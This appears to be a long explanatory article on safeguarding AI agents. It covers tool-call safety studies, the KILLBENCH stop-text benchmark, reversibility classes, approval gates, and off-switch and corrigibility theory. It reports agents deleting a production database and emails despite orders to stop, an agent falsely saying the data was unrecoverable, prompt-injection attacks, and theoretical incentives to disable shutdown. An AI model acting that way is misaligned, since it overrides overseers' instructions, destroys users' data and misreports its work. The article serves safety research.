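Human raters mostly judge text, so Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that training influences a model's words more than its tool calls. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked for evidence inside five open-weight models, first comparing how each model behaved with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in ordinary chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. The worst of the five, Qwen3-14B, had refused 75% of harmful requests in chat. Safety instructions reduced its rate of unsafe calls on those refused requests from 63% to 39%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 25% to 3%.

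The researchers then measured an internal signal associated with refusal. In four of the five models it was weaker when tools were present, and in all five a weaker signal made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented most of the unsafe calls in only one model, so the weaker signal is not the whole explanation. In the other four it prevented 13% to 34%, mostly by making the model stop calling tools rather than make safer calls. The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools and the chat versions did not, so some of the difference may come from wording.

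### KILLBENCH: asking an agent to stop

If a model doesn't refuse at the start, text it reads during the task might still make it stop. A website's owner could put such text on a page without access to the agent. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) built a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to test this kind of kill switch. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, cybercrime and collecting personal data, and ran the agents on copies of websites in a closed test environment. The stop text always appeared on the second page the agent visited.

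The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and a Qwen variant with its refusal training removed. Lee and colleagues tried four kinds of text: a direct order to stop, a notice citing computer-misuse laws, a string of characters that a program had optimised to trigger refusals, and AutoGuard. For AutoGuard, they used AI models to search for wording that would lead an agent to conclude that its task was illegitimate. They also ran 250 harmless tasks, on GPT-5.2 only, to measure false stops.

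| Text on the page | Harmful tasks halted, on average | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct order | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The halt rates count only agents that stopped as soon as they read the text, before doing anything harmful, and exclude tasks that an agent refused before seeing it. The best single result was 98.1%, for AutoGuard against an agent that used Grok-4.3 and could also see images of the page. But the averages are below 50%, and the two most effective texts also stopped most of the legitimate work. A shop that put the direct order on every page would block nearly every customer's agent.

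These figures are also optimistic because every agent that reached the second page received the text. A real agent might never visit that page or might drop the text while processing it. Lee and colleagues ran each combination once and did not check whether the agents that carried on succeeded in doing harm.

The main limitation is that the signal works only if the model complies. In runs where the agent's system prompt included an instruction to ignore stop signals on web pages, AutoGuard's average halt rate fell from 57% to 16%, and the direct order's fell from 63% to 8%. An emergency stop on a saw needs no compliance because it cuts the power. Likewise, cutting off an agent's credentials or shutting down its server works however the model responds. The off-switch game addresses the separate question of whether a system has any reason to accept being stopped.

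Better security could weaken this kind of stop signal further. CAISI explains that agents generally combine their developer's trusted instructions with emails, files and web pages in a single input, which lets attackers hijack them by hiding instructions in the data. KILLBENCH uses the same weakness to make agents stop. An agent that learns to ignore instructions from untrusted web pages will probably ignore instructions to stop as well, unless it can verify who sent them. Lee and colleagues propose an authenticated channel through which websites could state rules for agents, although a malicious agent could still ignore them.

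### What refusal can do that a gate cannot

In KILLBENCH runs with no stop text on the page, only the model's own refusal could halt an agent. GPT-5.2 stopped itself in 62% of the harmful tasks and Gemma 4 in 0.5%, so a company can't assume that the model it picks will provide this protection. Where the protection exists, though, it covers every website and tool the agent uses, including those nobody has written a rule for.

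Models can also refuse one request and accept another when both would lead to the same tool call. Nawal and colleagues gave three commercial models the same web addresses with two different requests, one for help with something harmful and one for a summary of the page. The models opened the page for 21% to 44% of the harmful requests and 93% to 99% of the summary requests. Because the tool call was the same in both cases, a gate that examined only the call would have had to allow both or block both.

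A gate that blocked pages on dangerous topics would do no better. When the researchers asked seven small models to use the same pages for protective or educational purposes, six opened them at least 99.7% of the time. The models were responding, though imperfectly, to the user's purpose. A more elaborate gate could also check the user's request, but interpreting the request would probably require an AI model, which would make the gate's decisions harder to audit.

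Checking calls one at a time can also fail when permitted calls are harmful in combination. An agent could look up a list of patients, then a database of medicines, and combine the two to work out something confidential. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their gate would miss this. A model can see the whole conversation, but their results give little reason to trust it to notice the problem.

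Some harm involves no tool call. Mistral-7B opened the page for only 8% of Nawal and colleagues' harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers to 67% of them, mostly from what it had learned in training. A gate on the web tool could have stopped very few of those answers, and better refusal training might have stopped more.

The two controls also work well together. In the GAP tests, blocking prevented the most leaks when the system prompt encouraged tool use, and the fewest when safety instructions had already made the models more careful. For the retailer, refusal deals with a user who asks the agent to steal customer records. It is much less likely to prevent the accidental deletion, but a gate that checks whether an action can be undone could hold that call without judging anyone's intentions.

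## Which agent actions can be undone

A gate that checks whether an action can be undone can't rely on the agent for the answer. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The agent then wrongly told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that the data could not be recovered.

According to SaaStr's account, the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and about as many company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. But nothing outside the model enforced this instruction. The agent could reach the live data because the app used a single database for both development and real use.

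Lemkin reported the deletion on 18 July. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. On 19 July he wrote that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, which probably means that Lemkin ran the rollback himself. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so its answer was probably a guess. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

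Replit then gave the agent access to that documentation and made restoring easier. It also separated development databases from live ones and kept the agent out of the live ones by default. This separation is a preventive control that would have protected SaaStr's records regardless of what information the agent had about backups.

A similar accident happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage a test inbox for weeks, and it had worked well, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox and to wait for her approval before acting, but it started deleting emails. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*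 that the real inbox was too large for the instructions that had worked in the test. He also mentions compaction, in which an agent condenses a long conversation to make room and may lose parts of it.

Tom's Hardware reports that Yue twice ordered the agent to stop, in different words, before running to her computer and killing the processes. In the post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she "couldn't stop it from my phone". Like KILLBENCH's stop texts, her messages could work only if the model complied.

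The agent's commands, visible in Yue's screenshot, moved emails to the trash. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she could probably have restored most of them, though it is unclear whether she did. These reports are all based on her posts, and the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page lists the event only as a reported attempt to delete emails.

### Three requirements for an exact undo

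Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose that an action is exactly restorable only if it meets three requirements:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The actor can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log can supply only the record needed to undo an action, and many logs don't contain it. For example, an entry showing that the retailer's agent deleted customer 4,117 doesn't contain that customer's address. Even if the log contains the whole record, someone still needs permission to write it back to the database. And if the agent has emailed the record to a stranger, a log can't undo the disclosure.

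Replit's checkpoints held SaaStr's earlier data, and Lemkin had the authority to restore it. PocketOS, by contrast, needed its hosting company to recover its database after the nine-second deletion. At Hugging Face, the agents put private data in public locations, so restoring the company's own systems could not undo the disclosure.

Undoing a restore can also require someone else's help. According to Replit's current documentation, restoring a backup doesn't delete the data it replaces, but customers need Replit's support staff to get that data back.

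### Five classes of action

From these requirements, Waghmare and Sufi build a scale of five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | Saving a new version of some code | Act, then notify someone |
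| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act alone |

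The difference between restorable and compensable actions can be small. In one common database program, deleting a newly created table sometimes leaves behind a harmless, empty internal table. Creating the table is then compensable but not restorable, because the database isn't exactly as it was.

If a call has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. A call the system doesn't recognise counts as R4, which is a fail-safe default. A company can move some actions to a lower class by saving a copy first. For example, the retailer's bulk deletion could become R1 if the gate confirmed, before the call ran, that a complete copy existed and the agent could restore it. If the copying failed, the deletion would keep its original class. Saving a copy doesn't lower the class of an action that discloses information.

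Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use a similar scale and argue that no improvement in the agent can remove the loss from an action that isn't exactly reversible, such as sending an email. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it means that a company that wants to make mistakes less damaging has to change the tools or the order of the work, perhaps by adding a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until last. Railway changed the tool when it gave every deletion a 48-hour delay.

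Zhai and colleagues also work out how much to undo when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. Suppose an agent has drawn up a guest list, booked a venue in Leeds and ordered catering there, and the organiser then moves the event to York. Under their rule, the agent finds the earliest step that conflicts with the new instruction and can't be exactly reversed, then goes back to just before it. Here that step is the booking, so the agent keeps the guest list, cancels the venue and the catering, and plans again. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this produced results about as good as starting over while wasting roughly a fifteenth as many completed steps.

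### Testing the classes

Waghmare and Sufi classified, by reversibility, 536 tools from 20 servers built to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Most of the tools (333) change nothing and are in class R0. Another 115 are in R4, the least reversible class, and they make up more than half of the tools that do change something. These figures count tools, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

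The protocol already lets toolmakers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. When the researchers translated these marks into classes, the results differed from their own labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The marks cannot express compensation. If a gate required approval for classes R2 and above, using the marks instead of the researchers' labels would remove the approval requirement for 20 tools and add it for 41 others.

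Waghmare and Sufi tested what such a gate might catch by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, on two public benchmarks. In 949 of these runs, the benchmark's designers had planted malicious instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those. They then counted how many of these actions each rule would have held for approval.

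| Rule | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes, with web visits treated as possible leaks | 29 | 1,904 |
| Reversibility classes, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The perfect score depends on how the gate treats web visits. Opening a web page looks like reading, but the request can also carry information out, so once the agent has read any data, the gate treats a request to an unapproved destination as R4. Without that rule, the five classes held 18 actions, the same number as the simpler rule of asking before every write, and saved only four approval requests. The experiment is good evidence for monitoring what information leaves through apparently harmless tools, but it gives little reason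 to prefer five classes to two.

All these rules would also interrupt people a lot. The 1,904 requests average about 1.6 per harmless run. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. People who receive so many requests may start approving them without reading them. A replay can't measure that or show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

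The labels are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance. One researcher, Sufi, reviewed a sample, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. His ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 of 148 tools, and he chose a less reversible class for 67. The sample included all 31 tools labeled R1, and he kept only one of them in that class. Errors in R1 matter most because it is the only class that lets an agent change something without asking first. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might see a change, which a clearer definition could fix.

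### Restoring a file can erase someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo procedures on small test files and databases. In one scenario, an agent edits a file, someone else later edits a different paragraph, and the agent's edit turns out to be a mistake. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the later work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit in all four. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

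The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, someone later added a row to it, and the researchers then deleted the table, which also removed the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a company that checked only for that would have counted the recovery as successful.

Replit's 2025 rollback similarly discarded everything that had happened since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. With this kind of undo, reversing a mistake found within an hour discards at most an hour of other people's work, but a mistake that an auditor finds three months later may be impractical to roll back even if the backup is perfect.

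Whether an action can be undone also depends on the software. In the researchers' tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from an editor with formatting. The researchers used different methods to test the browsers, so the browser may not explain the whole difference. Still, labeling "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible will be wrong for some users.

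### POLAR's search for an inverse

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks whether each proposed call can be undone, instead of giving each tool a fixed class. A person first writes down, for every tool that changes data, which tool can reverse it, under what conditions and at what loss. When the agent proposes a call, a program searches these rules for a sequence of other calls that would reverse it given the current data.

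Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a step that involves a loss such as a cancellation fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The score of the whole sequence is

**the lowest score of any step in it**

and the gate refuses the call if that is below 0.80 or if it finds no sequence at all. For example, steps scoring 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81 give an overall score of 0.81, so the call runs. Adding one irreversible step reduces the score to 0, and the gate blocks the call and reports which step was the problem.

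A high score means that the written rules include a way to undo the action, but the program never tests it, so the rules may be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi found such a gap in Git, which many developers use to track versions of their code. The documented undo for saving a version worked in ordinary cases but lost information about an unfinished merge.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks by 0.11 to 0.18, perhaps because these weaker models often made changes they should not have. The stronger models usually did worse with the gate. GPT-OSS-120B's retail score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The gate most often blocked this model from returning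 delivered goods, an ordinary customer request.

The search may not explain the improvements. In a separate test on airline tasks, the researchers removed almost all the usable inverses, so the gate blocked nearly every change. One small model's score still rose by 0.087, slightly more than the 0.080 gain with the full search. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented or how often it blocked harmless calls.

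### Irreversible and severe are different things

POLAR's trouble with returns shows why a gate shouldn't depend on reversibility alone. A typo in a thank-you email is irreversible once the supplier has read it, but it does little harm. A $2 million payment to the wrong account might be returned in full within a week, but a retailer that couldn't pay its staff in the meantime would still have suffered serious harm. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes don't replace checks on severity or authorisation.

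Waiting is more valuable when a severe action can't be undone. Suppose the retailer's agent proposes deleting some old customer records, which would save $300 in storage over the next year. There is a 10% chance that a tax inspector will ask for the records within a month, and not having them would then cost $2,000. Deleting them now has an expected value of $300 − $200 = $100, so it seems worth doing.

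Suppose the retailer waits a month, pays $25 for storage, and finds out whether the inspector wants the records. It then has a 90% chance of being able to delete them and save $275, and a 10% chance of keeping them and saving nothing. The expected value is $247.50, which is $147.50 more than deleting immediately, even though the retailer doesn't particularly dislike risk.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about building on wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Wilderness can't be restored once someone develops it, so preserving it keeps both options open. If better information may arrive later, the benefits of developing now must therefore be larger than a simple comparison of expected values would require.

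This is a reason to delay an agent's irreversible actions even when they look slightly beneficial, but only if someone is likely to learn something during the delay and waiting does little harm. Delaying a deletion by 48 hours usually does little harm, but delaying an urgent payment might do a lot.

### When the injurer can't pay

Even if nobody can undo a harm, the threat of paying for it might make companies careful. Logs help by showing who was responsible, which is one reason for legal duties to keep them. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harms larger than that, as the legal economist Steven Shavell explains in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984).

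Suppose a $20,000 gate would eliminate a 1% chance of a $10 million harm. The expected harm is $100,000, so the gate is worth buying. But if the company running the agent has only $1 million, it would pay at most 1% of that, or $10,000, on average. It saves money by going without the gate and leaving the victims to bear the rest of the loss.

Shavell also points out that liability deters less when injurers may escape being sued. Logs can help identify the injurer, as they did when OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the July attack to OpenAI's agents. But even a perfect log doesn't increase the amount a small company can pay in damages. Where harms are very large compared with what the injurer can pay, Shavell's argument supports requiring precautions in advance.

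One argument for relying on liability instead of rules is that companies often know more than regulators about their own risks. Liability lets them choose the cheapest precaution, while a badly written rule could require a useless gate. Another option is compulsory insurance, which can pay for harms that the company can't afford to cover. However, an insured company has less reason to be careful unless its insurer can check its precautions and set its premiums accordingly. A safety-stack record might help the insurer do this.

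### What a record and a gate cost

A company choosing between a record and a gate can compare their expected costs per action. With a record alone, it bears whatever harm it can't recover, plus the cost of recording:

**cost of a record = pH(1 − r) + k**

Here p is the chance that an action does harm, H is the size of the harm, r is the share that someone can recover afterwards, and k is the cost of recording the action. With a gate alone, the company bears the harm that the gate misses, plus the cost of false stops:

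**cost of a gate = pmH + (1 − p)fc**

In this formula, m is the share of harmful actions the gate misses, f is the share of harmless actions it stops, and c is the cost of each false stop.

Suppose each action by the retailer's agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $1 million of damage, so the expected harm is $10 per action. Recording an action costs one cent. The gate misses 10% of harmful actions and stops 1% of harmless ones, and each false stop costs $2. Harm that the gate misses therefore costs an average of $1 per action, and false stops add 2 cents.

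The retailer could also use both. If it can recover the same share of the harm that gets past the gate, the cost is pmH(1 − r) + (1 − p)fc + k.

| Share of harm recoverable | Record alone | Gate alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $0.51 | $1.02 | $0.08 |
| 90% | $1.01 | $1.02 | $0.13 |
| 0% | $10.01 | $1.02 | $1.03 |

A record costs half as much as a gate if the retailer can recover 95% of the harm, the same if it can recover about 90%, and almost ten times as much if it can recover nothing. Using both is much cheaper than using either alone when most of the harm is recoverable, and costs only a cent more than the gate alone when none is. With these numbers, adding the gate to a record saves money unless more than about 99.8% of the harm is recoverable.

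The 1% rate of false stops may be too low, since Waghmare and Sufi's gate would have requested approval for about 22% of the calls in harmless runs. If each request counts as a false stop costing $2, the gate costs $1.43 per action. It is still much cheaper than the record when none of the harm is recoverable, but the record becomes cheaper once about 86% of the harm is recoverable.

Severity also matters. If the worst outcome is a $1,000 loss and everything else stays the same, the log and the gate each cost about 2 cents per action, even if none of the loss is recoverable. A log is then a reasonable choice for an irreversible action. But Shavell's problem arises again if a developer could cause $1 million of damage and pay only $1,000 of it, because that developer would make the same calculation and might also choose the log.

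The chance of harm is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, but for large harms the choice doesn't depend much on it. Even if the true chance is ten times higher or lower than the retailer thinks, the break-even point stays close to 90%. When false stops and recording cost little compared with the expected harm, a gate is better than a record roughly whenever the share of harm the gate misses is smaller than the share that nobody can recover.

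The retailer can estimate the unrecoverable share by practising a restore on a spare system and checking what comes back, who has to help and what later work is lost. Lemkin could have recovered his data all along, but he learned this only after the deletion, and after the agent had wrongly reported that recovery was impossible.

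## The off-switch game: when a system leaves its switch alone

OpenClaw kept deleting emails after Summer Yue had twice told it to stop, so she killed its processes by hand. The agent did not resist, but a more capable system might. Researchers have studied this possibility mostly in theory, by working out what a machine would do about its off-switch if it always chose the action with the best expected result.

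### How a goal gives a machine a reason to stay on

Suppose the retailer's agent has paid 212 of 400 suppliers, and its goal is to pay as many as it can. If someone halts it now, 188 suppliers go unpaid. If the agent can disable the halt function without giving up any payments, doing so raises the number of suppliers it can expect to pay. It has this incentive even without a fear of death or an instruction to protect itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's later line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", summarizes the general argument that the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made in 2008.

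The argument assumes that the machine compares plans by their expected results and can affect the switch. Developers don't explicitly build language-model agents to make such comparisons, although training might produce similar behaviour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also criticises Turner and colleagues' mathematical version of the argument, which covers most of the goals an agent could have. It objects that what is true of most possible goals is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave, and developers don't pick goals at random. Still, some frontier models have interfered with shutdown in tests, according to research that *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites.

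### A game with three moves

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to one decision. A machine is considering an action that would be worth some amount U to a human. The machine's aim is to do as well as possible for the human, but it doesn't know U. It knows only how likely each value is. It has three moves:

- **Act** without asking, for example by disabling the switch first. This is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by probability.
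- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
- **Defer**, by telling the human what it plans to do and waiting. The human then either allows the action or switches the machine off.

A human who judges correctly allows the action if U is positive and switches the machine off if U is negative. The result is the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0), so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average.

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must then hold for the averages:

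**E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)**

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two moves. So the machine never does worse by deferring, and it does strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the retailer's agent plans to merge customer records that look like duplicates. The merge has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of mixing up different customers, which would be worth −20.

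- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The agent leaves the switch alone, without a rule telling it to, because the human's decision gives it new information. Even if the agent were 99% sure that the merge was safe, deferring would be worth 9.9 and acting only 9.7. A random power failure, by contrast, would carry no information about U, so the agent would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

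### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the merge has a 95% chance of being worth +10 and a 5% chance of being worth −5. The human judges wrongly 10% of the time, whether the merge is good or bad. Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25. If the agent defers, the human allows 90% of the good merges and 10% of the bad ones, so deferring is worth

**0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 5 = 8.525**

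The machine therefore prefers to act, in the sense that acting has the higher expected value.

| | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First merge (60% safe) | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Second merge (95% safe) | 9.25 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.525 |

In the first case, deferring is the best move until the human errs about 43% of the time, but in the second, acting becomes better at an error rate of just 2.6%. Almost all of the loss in the second case comes from false stops, which lower the expected value by 0.95, compared with 0.025 for the bad merges the human lets through. If the human still missed 10% of the bad merges but never stopped a good one, deferring would be worth 9.475 and the machine would defer again. An operator who stops things too readily therefore gives this kind of machine an incentive to get around the switch.

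Sometimes people would not want a system to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch, because the car's task is already clear and the toddler would be a poor judge of whether the car was doing it.

They also derive a general formula for the case in which the machine's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

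**advantage of deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × c**

Here s is how much the human's chance of allowing the action rises, on average, with each extra unit of the action's value, and c is the chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is very uncertain and the human's choices closely follow the action's value. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

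A machine with no information about what people want can't pick useful actions to propose, so making it as uncertain as possible is a poor way to get it to defer. In the paper's simulations, adding uncertainty beyond what the evidence justified made the machine defer more readily but also made it less useful, and usefulness fell more steeply when the machine had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that some uncertainty is still necessary, because a machine with none will not leave the switch alone if the human is imperfectly rational.

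The game has only one round, and the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the machine could learn about U another way, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

### When the machine's estimates are wrong

The machine compares its three moves using its own estimates. Suppose a bad merge in the second example has a true value of −500, but the machine estimates it at −5. The machine acts because it calculates that acting is worth 9.25. Acting is actually worth −15.5, while deferring to the same error-prone human would have been worth 6.05. Underestimating the harm gives the machine a reason to avoid the switch when the switch is most needed.

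*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can remove a machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands. In the paper's game, a safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. The machine is uncertain about the value, as it should be according to the analysis of the off-switch game. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus should be, so that the machine values the bad outcome at +54.

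The faulty machine values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are higher than the 1 it expects from the safe action and the 0 from shutting down, so nothing the human does can change its choice. In 5% of games this leads to a loss of 50, which takes 2.5 off the average. The human can't gain more than 2 in any of the other games, so the average is negative however well the human plays.

Carey then gives the machine a hard-coded override that makes it obey every shutdown order, even when it calculates that another action is better. The human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine heads for the risky one. That yields 1 in the 90% of games without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But when Carey adds a route around the point where the button works, the faulty machine takes it, and the average is negative again.

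The original theorem still holds, but it assumes that the machine has the right goal apart from the details it is uncertain about. Carey points out that people mainly want an off-switch for cases where such assumptions have failed. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module with code that engineers can verify, which would work even if the programmers had made large mistakes elsewhere. Similar reasoning supports a gate outside the model. Carey also says the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, a requirement that gates don't usually come with.

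### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows whether the action is good. An agent that has just read 10,000 files may know a lot that its operator doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate the consequences with an agent that is about to run a program to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer has the old or the new operating system, and the agent knows which of the two the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

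| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer with the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer with the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks first, the human has to decide without knowing which program it is. The human's best choice is to refuse on an old computer, where the average payoff is −1, and to agree on a new one, where it is +2. This policy is worth 1 overall.

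They can do better if the agent runs programs for the old system without asking and asks only about programs for the new one. A human who knows this policy can tell from being asked that the program is for the new system, and can refuse if the computer is old. This raises the average to 1.75. Under this policy, which is the best one, the agent bypasses the human half of the time, even though both players want the same result and neither makes a mistake.

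Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the agent knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, more information doesn't reliably lead to more deference. In another variant of the game, telling the human the exact version of the operating system raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the agent then defers less often under the best policy. Letting the agent send short messages can have the same effect.

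The machine can always defer if it can communicate everything it has observed. In the file example, if the approval request named the program's target system, asking every time would be worth 2, more than either of the other policies. This suggests that the content of an approval request matters as much as whether the agent has to make one.

These results assume that both players have the same goal, the human is rational, the game lasts one round and asking carries no penalty. Earlier work by Freedman and Gleave, which the paper cites, showed that the original result also depends on the last assumption. In the second merge, for example, a perfect human's judgement is worth only 0.25 more than acting immediately, so the machine acts without asking if waiting for an answer reduces the value by more than 0.25.

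### Writing a goal that leaves the switch alone

A year before the off-switch game, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, took a different approach and looked for a goal that would make a machine accept being switched off even if the rest of its goal was wrong. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. For a machine with a shutdown button, they want a goal that gives it

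- a reason to shut down when someone presses the button,
- no reason to prevent anyone from pressing it,
- no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it,
- a reason to make sure that any systems it builds also obey shutdown orders,
- and otherwise the same reasons as its ordinary goal.

Researchers still use this list, and Nayebi (2026) restates it as a definition of corrigibility.

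A machine can be rewarded for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the reward must equal what it expects to gain from its ordinary work. Suppose the expected reward from work is 10. If the reward for shutting down is 4, the machine has an incentive to keep people away from the button. If the reward is 15, it has an incentive to be switched off, and it might do something alarming to make people press the button. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the expected reward from work changes. If that rises to 12, the machine again has a reason to protect itself.

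Soares and colleagues therefore consider a reward that adjusts automatically, so that the machine's expected reward is always the same whether it is switched off or left on. They prove that such a machine shuts down when someone presses the button and won't give up any reward to make the press more or less likely. But it also won't give up any reward to keep its shutdown working. If it writes software for construction machines, for example, it won't do even slight extra work to make those machines stop when someone presses the button.

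The adjustment also creates an incentive to press the button. Suppose the machine will receive 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected reward from watching the toss is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected reward from being left on is 10. The adjustment gives the machine the same 10 for being switched off, so it builds the arm.

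No goal that Soares and colleagues tried met all five conditions. Before the off-switch game existed, they also doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough to make a machine accept being switched off. Their example is a machine that tries to make people feel satisfied and doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would pay close attention to how people reacted to each drug, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

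In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) examines why it is so hard to create an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems assume, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it plans by reasoning backwards from its later choices. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the first theorem, an agent that meets these assumptions and can influence the button will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will cause the press.

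In the off-switch game, a machine leaves its switch alone when the human is a perfect judge, because it takes a press of the switch as evidence that being off is better. This reasoning fails if the machine treats the human's judgement as unreliable.

*The Shutdown Problem* also shows that a more patient agent will give up more to manipulate the button. For instance, an agent that expects a reward of 1 a day and cares only about the next 10 days would give up to 10 to stay on, while one that cares equally about the next 1,000 days would give up to 1,000. This is awkward for developers, who want agents that can handle long projects.

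*Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions whether the theorem supports the claim that shutdown is catastrophically difficult. An agent can have a reason to prevent its shutdown but lack the means, and developers may be able to build agents that don't meet the theorem's assumptions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for dropping the common assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. If an agent is exactly indifferent between being on and being off, adding a penny to either option makes it prefer that option. An agent with incomplete preferences may still be unable to rank the two after the penny is added, so small changes needn't give it a reason to touch the button.

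### Learning to avoid interruptions

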